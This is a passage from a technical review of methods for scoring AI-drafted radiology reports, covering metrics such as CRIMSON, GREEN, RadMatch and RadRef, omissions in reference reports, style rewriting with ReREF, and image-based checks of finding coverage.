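The gap is large, but the test favors CRIMSON. The test's categories closely follow features the team designed into the score, such as sensitivity to the patient's age and no reward for normal findings. The rule for ties also helps CRIMSON, because a score that gives benign findings a weight of exactly 0 will produce exact ties, which a score based on wording rarely does. RadJudge is good evidence that CRIMSON does what its designers intended, but much weaker evidence that it would do as well on cases someone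 else had chosen.

RadPref is less tailored to CRIMSON. It has 100 cases, each with a radiologist's report and two alternative reports. The alternatives were reports generated by MedGemma, reports on other patients, or versions in which a language model had added, changed or removed findings. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every alternative from 1 ("completely wrong or clinically dangerous") to 5 (equivalent to the original). The team checked whether the difference between two reports' scores matched the difference between their ratings. CRIMSON matched the ratings better than any other score tested, and nearly as well as the radiologists agreed with one another.

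RadPref tests severity weights better than error counts do, because a radiologist who gives an overall rating can treat one missed emergency as worse than three trivial errors. However, reports on other patients are probably easy to tell from good ones. The ratings also combine omissions with false findings, so strong agreement with them does not show that CRIMSON detects omissions well. CRIMSON did much worse in *RadRef*, where it showed almost no agreement with readers who judged 100 cases against the X-ray itself.

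Both tests cover only chest X-rays. Baharoon and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers, the rules for details and the measurement thresholds were made for chest X-rays, and that other types of imaging would need new ones.

### Whether to count normal findings

CRIMSON's most disputed design choice is to ignore normal findings. The main benefit is that developers cannot raise the score by adding sentences about normal structures. The four extra normal statements that raise the example draft's GREEN score to 0.90 leave its CRIMSON score at 0.43.

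Baharoon and colleagues left normal findings out of CRIMSON because radiologists' reporting styles vary. Jeong and colleagues' results support this choice, since CRIMSON was the most stable of the scores they tested when the style of the radiologist's report changed.

The drawback is that a draft can omit a pertinent negative with little or no penalty. If the patient in the example had no pneumothorax and only the radiologist's report included this, the draft would still get a perfect CRIMSON score of 1.0. RadSEM gives normal findings 10% of the weight, a share Yang and colleagues kept small because they expect abnormal findings to matter most in practice. The draft's RadSEM score would be 0.98, the same as if it had left out "heart size normal" instead.

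The same choice appears outside chest X-rays. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), the instructions for grading brain scan reports say to ignore omitted negatives such as "No hemorrhage." Under these instructions, a negative statement matters only if it denies something the radiologist reported. But if a patient may be having a stroke, doctors need to rule out bleeding before giving clot-dissolving drugs, so "no hemorrhage" can be the most important sentence in the report.

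RadMatch extracts both normal and abnormal findings and puts each one into one of four tiers (critical, urgent, notable or routine). Corbière and colleagues adapted these tiers from American College of Radiology guidance. The tier of a negative finding depends on the question it answers. If a doctor orders a CT scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error, whereas omitting a routine normal statement is not an error.

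Because RadMatch counts only errors, it can penalize a missing pertinent negative without rewarding drafts for adding extra normal statements. Unlike CRIMSON's, its records also distinguish findings the draft omitted from findings it denied.

Baharoon and colleagues' argument about style is a good reason to ignore routine normal findings, but a weak one for ignoring the answer to the doctor's question, because professional standards expect every report to give it. Their assumption that radiologists start from a normal template is a better defense. If the template already contains "no pneumothorax," the draft does not need to supply it. But the sentence would then be in the report whether or not anyone had checked for a pneumothorax.

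RadMatch depends on a clear indication, and it treats anything the radiologist did not mention as absent, so it would penalize a draft for reporting a nodule that the radiologist left out. Its main result, the number of significant errors, gives a missed embolism the same weight as a missed 7 mm gallbladder polyp. But RadMatch can report recall for critical and urgent findings alone, which is more useful for a safety test.

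When radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted. That figure does not show how many errors RadMatch missed.

### Other ways to grade severity

GREEN classifies errors only as significant or insignificant, while CRIMSON uses four tiers. GREEN counts a missed pneumothorax and a missed nodule as one significant error each, which is why the example draft scores 0.83 on GREEN and 0.43 on CRIMSON.

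*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier attempt at finer grading. It uses a language model to list the fewest line-by-line corrections that would turn the draft into the radiologist's report. Each correction deletes, rewrites or inserts a line, and the model rates the error it fixes as not actionable (1), actionable but not urgent (2), urgent (3) or emergent (4). The evaluator takes either the sum or the maximum of the ratings.

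Summing the scores makes four trivial corrections count as much as one missed emergency. Taking the maximum gives a draft that misses one emergency the same score as a draft that misses five. An evaluator who uses this method should report both the sum and the maximum.

When Huang and colleagues gave the software two reports that meant the same thing in different words, Claude 3 Opus, the better of the two models at most of the correction tasks, still made 3.5 corrections per report on average, while GPT-4 made 0.75. Claude rated most of its corrections as not actionable, but each one adds at least one point, so a harmless difference in wording could add nearly as many points as a missed emergency.

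GPT-4 was worse than Opus at recognizing omissions, however. In one test set, two radiologists had corrected AI drafts of reports on 100 chest X-ray studies. When a radiologist had inserted at least one missing line, Opus also inserted one 94% of the time and GPT-4 only 69%. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4 often rewrote a wrong line in cases where the radiologist had deleted it and inserted a new one. The corrected report may be the same either way, but an evaluator who counted insertions would undercount omissions.

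In *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) graded types of error instead. They worked with physicians to define 12 types and assign each a low, medium or high clinical risk level, then combined these into a risk-weighted score called CREST. They used the scheme to analyze errors by three models on 685 expert-annotated chest X-ray cases. Fixed risk levels are easier to apply consistently than a fresh judgment about every finding. But they can separate a missed pneumothorax from a missed calcification only if the two are listed as different types of error, and they take little account of the patient's age or the indication.

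Evaluators can also have radiologists grade the reports. In *MonteRET* (2026), human readers graded AI-generated chest CT reports in ten regions on a five-level scale, from "strongly acceptable" to "strongly unacceptable." The worst grade covers errors with immediate, potentially life-threatening consequences, such as omitting a finding that needs emergency treatment. Grading by region keeps a critical omission in one part of the body from being averaged out over a long report. For chest X-rays, *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) uses a simpler scheme that labels each of 12 categories of finding for accuracy (correct, incorrect or missing) and for relevance. A missing finding counts as consequential only if it is relevant.

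Most of these schemes use the same severity levels everywhere, but Mall and colleagues plan a score whose weights each hospital or clinic could adjust. An emergency department would give more weight to detecting acute findings, and a cancer clinic would give more to precise description and comparison with earlier scans. But a company that can adjust the weights can choose ones that favor its own model, so the evaluator should set them before scoring any drafts.

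## Choosing the reference report

A reference-based score measures how closely a draft agrees with one radiologist's choices about what to mention and how to word it. A good draft can therefore score badly because the radiologist left out a real finding or reported the same findings in a different style. An evaluator can correct for differences in style using the text alone, but someone has to look at the image again to recover a missing finding.

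### References that leave out real findings

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* checks how often reports in the CheXpert collection omit findings. Two radiologists rated conditions on a sample of 332 X-rays, and the researchers counted a condition as present if either thought it was definitely or probably there. The researchers then looked for those conditions in the findings and impression sections of the original reports.

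| Condition | X-rays on which a radiologist saw it | Original report silent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 142 | 16 | 11.3% |
| Atelectasis | 55 | 21 | 38.2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |

These shares are probably somewhat high, because a finding counted if even one radiologist rated it "probably" present. Some omissions may also have been deliberate. In intensive care, a doctor often orders an X-ray only to check a tube, and the radiologist may not mention a slightly enlarged heart.

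Other studies found quite different rates. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, two radiologists compared the findings sections of 97 MIMIC-CXR reports with the images. They judged 30 (31%) unacceptable, meaning that something relevant to the patient was wrong or missing. They did not grade the impressions, so a finding that appeared only there may have counted as missing.

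In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine Mayo Clinic radiologists reviewed original and AI-written reports without knowing which was which. Three radiologists reviewed each study and ignored matters of style. Among the 561 studies with complete reviews, 8.0% of the original reports had at least one omission and 3.0% had an error that could affect care. The CheXpert radiologists rated each condition separately, which probably reveals more omissions than correcting finished reports, as these reviewers did. An evaluator should therefore not assume that any of these rates apply to a new set of references.

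Findings missing from the reference reports can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose 100 X-rays show an enlarged heart and the radiologists reported it in 56 of them, close to the CheXpert rate. Assume also that every enlarged heart either model mentions is real.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions, among the 56 reported hearts | 50 | 45 |
| Mentions, among the 44 unreported hearts | 10 | 35 |
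| Recall against the reports | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Precision against the reports | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| F1 against the reports | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| True recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Model B finds a third more of the enlarged hearts than model A, but its F1 is much lower because the score counts 35 of its correct findings as false positives. Model A also scores higher on recall.

If radiologists left findings out at random, recall against their reports would be a fair estimate of true recall, because a model would do equally well on reported and unreported cases. For cardiomegaly, the CheXpert researchers found that the X-rays with unreported cases differed systematically from those with reported ones. They detected no such difference for effusion or atelectasis. The unreported cases of cardiomegaly are probably the subtle ones, and a coverage test is most informative on those.

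### ReREF: the same findings in another style

Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of style by rewriting reference reports without changing their clinical meaning, a method they call ReREF. With a radiologist's guidance, they first grouped the differences between reports into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Template or prose | A heading for each region, or continuous sentences |
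| | Section | A comparison with an earlier X-ray in the findings, the impression or both |
| Completeness | Scope | Every normal structure, or mainly the key abnormalities |
| Granularity | Anatomical detail | "Heart size and mediastinal contours normal", or "normal cardiomediastinal silhouette" |
| | Measurements | A cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55, or "mild cardiomegaly" |
| Language | Terminology | "Cardiomegaly", or "enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
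| | Hedging | "Worrisome for", or "concerning for" |
| | Negation | "No pleural effusion", or "pleural spaces are clear" |

The rewriting works as a loop between two prompts to o3, a language model from OpenAI:

1. A generator receives the original report and one target style, with definitions and examples. It rewrites the findings and impression and may not add information.
2. A verifier checks that the new version is clinically equivalent to the original and has the intended style. It also flags rewrites that are impossible, such as adding measurements to a report that has none.
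3. If the new version fails, the generator tries again, up to five times. After that, the researchers exclude that rewrite of that report.

Thirteen radiologists then judged 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, 10 for each combination of 12 styles and four datasets. Two radiologists rated each pair, a third joined if they disagreed, and a fourth decided if all three differed. They rated 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and 9.4% as having a minor discrepancy. Six pairs (1.2%) had a major discrepancy, meaning a difference that could lead a doctor to a different decision. In 92.7% of pairs, the radiologists judged the rewritten report at least as realistic as the original.

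This is good evidence that the rewrites are safe for comparing models in general, but weaker evidence that they are safe for testing coverage. The radiologists were instructed to treat a report listing every normal finding as equivalent to one mentioning only the key abnormalities. A rewrite could therefore omit "no pneumothorax" and still pass, even if the ordering doctor had asked about it.

### How much style changes the scores

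Jeong and colleagues used the method to test nine open models on 13,533 chest X-ray studies from four datasets. They scored each model's findings section against the original reference and against every possible rewrite.

To compare scores on different scales, they divided each change in a model's average score by the usual spread of that score across models and datasets. They then calculated the interquartile range of these changes, the width of the band containing the middle half. A rewrite that lowered every model's score equally would have a range of 0, so the range measures how unevenly a change of style affects different models.

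| Score | Mean range over all rewrites | Range for the worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

CRIMSON is the most stable score, largely because it ignores normal findings. The two scores that use language models to compare reports did better than the three that rely more on wording or extracted terms. However, some of the spread is probably noise, because each dataset counts equally in these ranges even though CheXpert Plus supplied only 61 studies and ReXGradient-160K supplied 10,000.

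One case shows how much GREEN can depend on the phrasing of normal findings. The radiologist reported a stable granuloma (a small, usually harmless scar) in the left lung, along with several normal findings. A draft by the model CheXagent missed the granuloma but agreed with the radiologist on the normal findings, and GREEN gave it 0.833, the score for five matched findings and one significant error. After ReREF condensed the normal findings into a short summary, GREEN no longer matched any of them, and the score fell to 0.

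The draft missed the same granuloma in both comparisons. The rewritten reference kept the abnormal findings, and the draft matched nothing in it, so the original 0.833 must have come from normal findings alone. Recall on abnormal findings would have been 0 against both references, which makes 0.833 the more misleading score for a coverage test.

The reference's style can also change which model appears to be best. On MIMIC-CXR, RadCliQ-v1 ranked Libra first and CheXOne third. When the references were rewritten to condense their normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second, even though the models' drafts were unchanged. Across all 12 rewrites, Libra was significantly worse than CheXOne in six, tied with it in four and significantly better in two.

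Models score better when the reference report uses the same wording they do. MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on ReXGradient-160K, and MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%. When the references used that word in place of "heart" and "mediastinum", MedVersa's RadCliQ-v1 score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma-4B's worsened by 0.13.

Most changes in ranking were smaller. A typical rewrite reversed about 7% of the comparisons between two models under RadCliQ-v1 in a way that also changed the statistical conclusion. Combining several style changes, as real radiologists do, generally led to more reversals.

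Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the test's design. Jeong and colleagues compared only findings sections, so the reference lost any finding that a rewrite moved to the impression. Comparing findings alone is common. In September 2026, the ReXrank leaderboard had 29 models for findings alone and nine for findings plus impression. An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing both sections together.

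Stability is not enough to recommend a score, because a score that covers few findings will naturally change little with style. Rankings based on CheXbert F1 seldom changed significantly, but the researchers used the five-label version, which leaves out pneumothorax.

### Differences between hospitals

ReREF simulates differences in style, while *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) starts from real ones. It uses 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The American reports were long and divided into subsections, and the Taiwanese ones were full of abbreviations. One Saudi report contained only a single finding and the phrase "otherwise unremarkable study".

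The team had GPT-4 rewrite all 240 reports in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then insert a few errors to imitate AI drafts. They scored each imitation draft against the original report and against the rewritten one. At every hospital, six of the seven automatic scores were significantly better against the rewritten report, whose style matched the draft's. For the Taiwanese reports, average BLEU-2, which measures overlap in words and word pairs, was 0.17 against the originals and 0.72 against the rewritten versions.

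The jump is that large partly because each imitation draft was a lightly edited copy of the rewritten report, so the two were bound to share most of their words. Real drafts would differ more from any reference.

Agreement with human judgment is the more useful result. An internal medicine physician and a radiology resident counted the errors in the drafts. At one or more hospitals, each of the six style-sensitive scores tended to be higher for drafts with more errors. This remained true after GPT-4 had standardized the references. Two Australian cases show how this can happen. The BLEU-2 score was 0.42 for a draft with six errors, including an invented pneumothorax, and 0.09 for a draft that had one error but spelled out more normal findings than the radiologist did.

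The exception was a version of FineRadScore that counts the lines GPT-4 would correct. Its correlation with the error counts was between 0.34 and 0.60 with the original reports as references, and between 0.52 and 0.78 with the standardized ones. The correlation improved at five of the six hospitals.

Banerjee and colleagues' study provides little evidence about omissions. The examples in GPT-4's instructions involved stating that a present condition was absent, inventing a condition, or changing a detail such as size, but none involved deleting a finding. Both this study and ReREF covered only chest X-rays, so neither measured how reference style affects scores for CT reports.

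### Preparing references for a test

The evaluator should have radiologists check the reference reports against the images before adjusting the reports' style, because every rewritten version will repeat any omissions in the original. Ideally, the radiologists should list what they see before reading the report, so that its wording does not guide their search. For 500 studies and two radiologists, this means 1,000 readings, or 50 hours at three minutes each, plus time to settle disagreements. Sharma and colleagues planned 1,800 readings for 600 Mayo Clinic studies and had to exclude 39 studies because a review was missing or invalid.

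Checking only the findings on which the draft and the reference disagree takes less work than a full check. But it can only raise the draft's measured recall, because each correction to the reference either adds a true finding that the draft contains or removes a false one that it lacks. If both reports miss a nodule, nobody looks for it. This method is reasonable for estimating how many of the draft's apparent false findings are real, but it should not replace a full check in a test of omissions.

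Even a full check leaves some uncertainty. Two radiologists who graded the same reports for *RadRef* agreed only modestly on which had more omissions, and some nodules are visible only on CT. The evaluator should therefore record disputed findings and state coverage both with and without them.

The references should also match reporting practice where the drafts will be used. Jeong and colleagues recommend this for hospitals considering a model, because following local conventions may be part of what makes a report good. The evaluator therefore needs recent reports from the same hospital and, if possible, the same kind of department. Collecting them takes time and requires access to patient records, and the scores can't be compared with published ones. Local reports also omit findings that the hospital's radiologists tend to leave out. If they rarely mention mild cardiomegaly, a draft that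 never mentions it will still score well.

Testing detail requires detailed references. If the reference says only "right lung nodule", an evaluator cannot check whether the draft named the correct lobe. Rewriting helps little, because ReREF can remove measurements but could almost never add them without inventing them. Radiologists have to write the extra detail, so these references are the most expensive. Longer references also contain more minor findings, so recall will fall for reasons unrelated to safety unless the evaluator reports it separately for each significance tier.

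Finally, the evaluator can score every draft against several equivalent rewrites of its reference, as well as the original, and report the spread. If a model's recall on abnormal findings is 0.78 against the original references and between 0.71 and 0.80 against the rewrites, a second model that scores 0.76 against the originals is not clearly worse. Jeong and colleagues advise accepting a conclusion about a model only if it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of style. The worst result matters most for safety, but the evaluator should first check that the rewrite that produced it didn't change the clinical content.

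This step needs computing time more than radiologists' time. With 12 styles, five attempts per style and two prompts per attempt, one report could need up to 120 calls to a language model, and each draft would then need 12 extra scores. A few locally used styles would be enough for most tests. A radiologist should still check a sample, because at a 1.2% rate of major discrepancies, about 12 in every 1,000 references would be altered. The evaluator should also decide in advance which negative findings are required and reject any rewrite that drops one.

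An independent report by a second radiologist varies the style and, unlike a rewrite of the first report, may include findings that the first radiologist missed. It requires another full reading of every study, and the evaluator has to decide which report is right when the two conflict.

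## Scoring coverage from the image without a reference report

Reference-based scores cannot detect a finding that is missing from both the draft and the reference report, such as the nodule in the central-line case. They are also unavailable when a hospital would most want them, because the software writes its draft before the radiologist's report exists. An image-based score avoids both problems by comparing the draft with findings that another AI model estimates from the X-ray, but it depends on how accurate those estimates are.

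### How RadRef works

In *RadRef*, a team at the University of Virginia describes a score that needs only a chest X-ray, a draft and the indication. It uses a fixed vocabulary of 69 findings and works in four steps:

1. **Questions about the image.** A vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, answers two questions about each finding: whether it is present, and whether the X-ray is free of it. The software averages the probability of "yes" to the first question and the probability of "no" to the other. This average is the image belief, a number from 0 (certainly absent) to 1 (certainly present).
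2. **Free descriptions.** Another model, RadVLM-7B, describes the X-ray five times without any prompt about particular findings. If the share of descriptions that mention a finding is higher than the belief, the share replaces the belief.
3. **Claims in the report.** A language model marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the draft. It treats "possible effusion" as an assertion and expands "lungs are clear" into a denial of every finding that the phrase rules out.
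4. **Scoring.** The software compares each claim with the belief, weights the results and adds them up.

The paired questions guard against a model's tendency to say yes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for both questions, the belief is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, as it should be when the answers are uninformative. The descriptions have no such safeguard. They can only raise a belief, so if RadVLM-7B repeatedly describes a finding that isn't in the image, the finding will count as present in the score.

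Some findings in the vocabulary are special cases of others. For example, consolidation is a type of lung opacity. If the beliefs support both, the score includes only the more specific one to avoid counting the same abnormality twice.

The score for each finding comes from the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts based on the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The team treats the report as a forecast q, which is 1 if the report asserts the finding, 0 if it denies it and 1/2 if it is silent. With an image belief I, the expected score is

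B = −[I(1 − q)² + (1 − I)q²]

This comes to I − 1 for an assertion, −I for a denial and −1/4 for silence. Subtracting the value for silence from all three gives the rule that RadRef uses:

| What the report does | Score for the finding |
|---|---|
| Asserts it | belief − 3/4 |
| Denies it | 1/4 − belief |
| Does not mention it | 0 |

An assertion therefore earns credit only if the belief is above 0.75, and a denial earns credit only if the belief is below 0.25. Between those values, a report scores best by not mentioning the finding.

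### Scoring the central-line case

The table below lists invented beliefs for five findings in the example and the unweighted scores they produce. It leaves out the line and the calcification to keep the arithmetic short.

| Finding | Image belief | Radiologist's report | AI draft | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.90 | 0.15 (asserted) | 0 (silent) | 0.15 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.95 | 0.20 (asserted) | 0.20 (asserted) | 0.20 |
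| Nodule | 0.80 | 0 (silent) | 0 (silent) | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.05 | 0.20 (denied) | 0.20 (denied) | 0.20 |
| Consolidation | 0.10 | 0.15 (denied) | 0.15 (denied) | 0.15 |
| Total | | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The radiologist's report scores below the maximum because it omits the nodule. A draft that mentioned the nodule would gain 0.05 here but lose credit under CRIMSON.

If the draft stated "no pneumothorax", that sentence would score 0.25 − 0.90 = −0.65 and the total would fall to −0.10, which is worse than an empty report would score. Not mentioning pneumothorax only loses the 0.15 that a correct assertion would have earned. Penalizing a false denial more than an omission is reasonable for a report that goes straight to the ordering doctor, who might act on the denial. It fits a draft less well, because an omission gives the reviewing radiologist nothing to check.

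The table also shows two weaknesses. Omitting the pneumothorax lowers the score less than omitting the statement that the heart is normal, because the image model is slightly more confident about the heart. And if the belief in the nodule were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the highest possible score for it would be 0. The score would then no longer show the radiologist's omission, and a draft that correctly reported the nodule would lose 0.05. The score is therefore least able to detect omissions of subtle findings, which an image model is likely to be unsure about.

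### Weights and normalization

RadRef deals with the first weakness by weighting each finding by its relevance to the indication. A language model puts every finding into one of five tiers:

| Tier | t | t² |
|---|---|---|
| The exam was ordered to evaluate this finding | 1 | 1 |
| Same organ system | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Moderately relevant | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Incidental | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated | 0.1 | 0.01 |

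The weight is w = t² × confidence, where confidence is |2I − 1| or the share of descriptions that mention the finding, whichever is larger. A further factor, g = √|I − 0.5|, shrinks the contribution of findings about which the image model is unsure. The score for the report is

RadRef = Σ (w × g × s) / Σ (w × m)

where s is the score for each finding and m is the highest score that any report could earn for it. Dividing by the attainable total keeps X-rays with many clear findings from producing higher scores than X-rays with few. Because g appears only in the numerator, even a perfect report usually scores below 1.

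Suppose that the language model puts the pneumothorax in the first tier, the effusion and consolidation in the second, the heart in the third and the nodule in the fourth, and that the free descriptions change nothing.

| Report | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect report | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Radiologist's report (omits the nodule) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| AI draft, silent on the pneumothorax | 0.73 | 0.40 |
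| AI draft, denies the pneumothorax | −0.13 | −0.64 |

The weights rightly make the missing pneumothorax count for more. But they also reduce the penalty for the missing nodule to almost nothing, because an incidental finding gets less than a tenth of the weight of the main one. When a finding could be cancer, its relevance to the indication doesn't reliably show how serious it is. To catch such omissions, an evaluator should list the findings with high beliefs that the draft does not mention and have a radiologist review them.

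A real case in the paper shows the same imbalance between findings. The radiologist reported a possible effusion, to which the image model assigned a belief of 0.80. A draft by MAIRA-2 left it out, and one of the radiologists reviewing the drafts marked this as an omission. Asserting the effusion added only 0.01 to the radiologist's score, while ruling out a pneumothorax added 0.08 to both scores. The radiologist scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2 scored 0.04, so the ranking was right, but the omission contributed very little to the gap.

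### Dependence on the image model and the vocabulary

The Virginia team tested the score on 50 X-rays, each with four candidate reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. The score agrees with the radiologists on a pair of reports if it ranks the one with fewer omissions and false findings higher, and guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement depends heavily on which model answers the questions about the image.

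| Model | AUROC for findings | Share of beliefs that are confident | Agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.824 | 55.2% | 73.1% (60.9–84.4) |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.696 | 36.2% | 68.6% (57.1–79.6) |
| RadVLM-7B | 0.878 | 6.5% | 60.0% (47.3–73.6) |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.587 | 37.8% | 43.3% (32.6–54.1) |

A belief counts as confident if it is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. RadVLM-7B was best at telling present findings from absent ones, but so few of its beliefs were confident that they gave the score little information. MedGemma-4B was overconfident. Its average belief was 0.746 for findings that a candidate report asserted and the radiologist's report denied, so the score barely penalized a typical false finding. An evaluator who replaces the image model, even with a smaller version of the same one, has to validate the score again.

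The 73.1% excludes ties, and RadRef gave the two reports different scores in only 61.8% of the pairs. If a tie counts as half right, agreement is 64.3%. The candidates were also real reports on other patients, which probably differ from the X-ray in more obvious ways than an AI draft would.

Vocabulary also affects the score, especially for omissions. When the team replaced the 69 findings with 62 terms from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical terminology, overall agreement fell from 73.1% to 69.3%, but agreement on omissions fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. The shorter list was not the cause, because grouping the original findings into the same number of concepts left agreement on omissions at 69.3%. The image model's answers evidently depend on how the questions name the findings. A hospital that substituted its own terms could lose most of the score's ability to detect omissions, even though the method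 would look unchanged.

Other tests show that the score does use the X-ray. When the team scored reports against other patients' X-rays, agreement with the radiologists fell by about four standard deviations of the results from 20 random re-pairings. The evidence that the score depends on the patient's indication is weaker. With the correct indication, RadRef ranked the radiologist's report above MAIRA-2's in 66.5% of 498 studies. Using a random patient's indication lowered this by 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Replacing the five tiers with a division into rated and unrated findings lowered it by 14.1 points, so graded weights clearly help, but it is less clear that they have to come from the right patient's indication. This may be partly because indications for chest X-rays are often similar.

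The score is also too unreliable to judge a single report. Among 500 X-rays, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero, so RadRef rated them worse than an empty report. Some of those reports may have been wrong, but nobody checked, and errors by the image model more likely explain most of the negative scores. When the team used Lingshu-32B instead of MedGemma-27B, the share of reports below zero changed by 15.4 percentage points. The score is better suited to averaging over many drafts, for example to check whether a drafting system gets worse after an update.

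### Plain recall against the image

A simpler method would treat every finding with a belief of at least 0.5 as present and calculate recall. In the example, the pneumothorax, the effusion and the nodule meet this threshold. The draft lists one of them as present and the radiologist's report lists two, so their recall is 1/3 and 2/3.

The Virginia team tried this on all 69 findings, and recall agreed with the radiologists on only 42.2% of pairs. Recall also tended to be higher for longer reports (a tau of 0.30 between score and length), because a report that asserts more findings will cover more of the image model's list. RadRef, scored on the same full list, reached 68.6% agreement, and its scores had almost no relation to length (a tau of −0.07).

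However, the 42.2% measures agreement on omissions and false findings together, and recall is not meant to detect false findings. On omissions alone, recall agreed with the radiologists on 63.2% of pairs, compared with 67.4% for RadRef. The difference is small, and recall is much easier to interpret. To test coverage, an evaluator could reasonably report image-based recall along with a separate limit on false findings. RadRef's count of false findings would work for that limit, since it is just the number of assertions with a belief below 0.25.

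### What RadRef leaves out

RadRef checks whether a report mentions a finding, but not its side, severity or change over time. If the draft in the example put the pneumothorax in the left lung, it would still get full credit. RadRef also ignores recommendations and any finding outside the vocabulary. The team tested it only on MIMIC-CXR and acknowledges that the models involved may have seen some of those X-rays during training.

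The image model may also overlook the omitted findings that the score is supposed to catch, if it learned from reports that left them out. If MedGemma gave a mildly enlarged heart a low belief for this reason, a draft that wrongly called the heart normal would earn credit. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* proposes training that treats an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent, which improved detection of unreported findings. A model trained this way might also assess images better, although the researchers developed the method for writing reports.

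### Other ways to compare a report with the image

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a simpler checker for nine findings. An image classifier gives each finding a score, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. If a finding's image score is high, the checker flags an omission whether the report denies the finding or doesn't mention it.

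On 524 pairs of reports and image scores, the language-model checker judged 98.5% correctly, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules given the same scores. But the rules recognized omissions just as well (98.2% correct, against 97.4% for the checker), which suggests that noticing a missing finding in a text is easy once the image evidence is right. The test doesn't measure how often that evidence is right, because the researchers paired reports with scores from other patients' X-rays and treated the scores as correct. None of the pairs tested pneumothorax.

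An evaluator might instead ask a model to describe the image and use that description as a substitute reference. But it is hard to know how to interpret findings that the description doesn't mention. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had one model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray and another judge sentences from reports using only the checklist. The judging model accepted between 1% and 97% of the statements that correctly ruled out a finding the checklist omitted, depending on the model.

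Marking every unmentioned finding as absent led most of the judging models to accept correct denials. But they also accepted about 90% or more of false denials, where the report denied a finding that was present according to the study's labels but missing from the checklist. RadRef avoids this problem by asking the image model about every finding in the vocabulary.

Image-based scoring is at an earlier stage for CT. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) trains a small classifier to predict findings from a drafting model's internal representation of the scan, then compares those predictions with the findings in the draft. A finding that appears only in the predictions is one the model could have reported but did not. The method cannot reveal findings that the representation fails to capture, and it covers only 18 abnormalities,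 with labels taken from radiologists' reports.

*RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models can check proposed changes to a report against an abdominal CT scan. The changes came from real cases in which a senior radiologist had revised a trainee's report, and about two-thirds were additions. The researchers added incorrect changes so that models could not succeed by approving everything. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, correctly classified 69% of the changes as supported, partly supported or unsupported, whereas always answering "supported" would have been right 48% of the time. Newer models may do better, but 69% accuracy is a weak basis for a CT coverage score. The task is also easier than finding omissions, because the model is told which finding to look for.

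### Checkers that start from the report

Some image-based tools check only what a draft states. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on more than 27 million true and false pairings of findings with X-rays. The false pairings were made by reversing a finding, moving it or replacing it with another. For each finding in a draft, the model predicts whether it is real and marks where it should be. It judged findings correctly at least 90% of the time on four datasets, and its estimates of how many errors each drafting system made closely matched estimates based on verified findings.

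The researchers left omitted findings to future work because their model, though it can handle a very large vocabulary, receives only the findings in the draft. In the central-line case, every sentence in the draft is true, so even an ideal fact-checker of this kind would find no errors.

*EviGround-CT* (Li, Ni and Li, 2026) takes each sentence that reports an abnormality on a chest CT scan and predicts the region of the scan that supports it. Using the full sentence instead of the type of finding raised the number of supported findings from 36 to 50 out of 137. Because the method checks only sentences that report an abnormality, it would miss both an omitted pleural effusion and a false "no pleural effusion".

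Tools that act on such checks can make coverage worse. Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026), in *CheXPoT*, used an image classifier to check drafts by MedGemma-4B on 4,145 chest X-rays, then had a language model rewrite the drafts without the unsupported claims. Micro-averaged precision on the 14 CheXpert labels rose from 0.19 to 0.47, and recall appeared to rise too, from 0.29 to 0.52. But more than half of the positive labels were "No Finding", for which recall rose from 0.15 to 0.67. The other labels show what happened to the abnormalities:

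| Label | Cases | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 101 | 0.317 | 0.149 |
| Pleural effusion | 444 | 0.441 | 0.223 |
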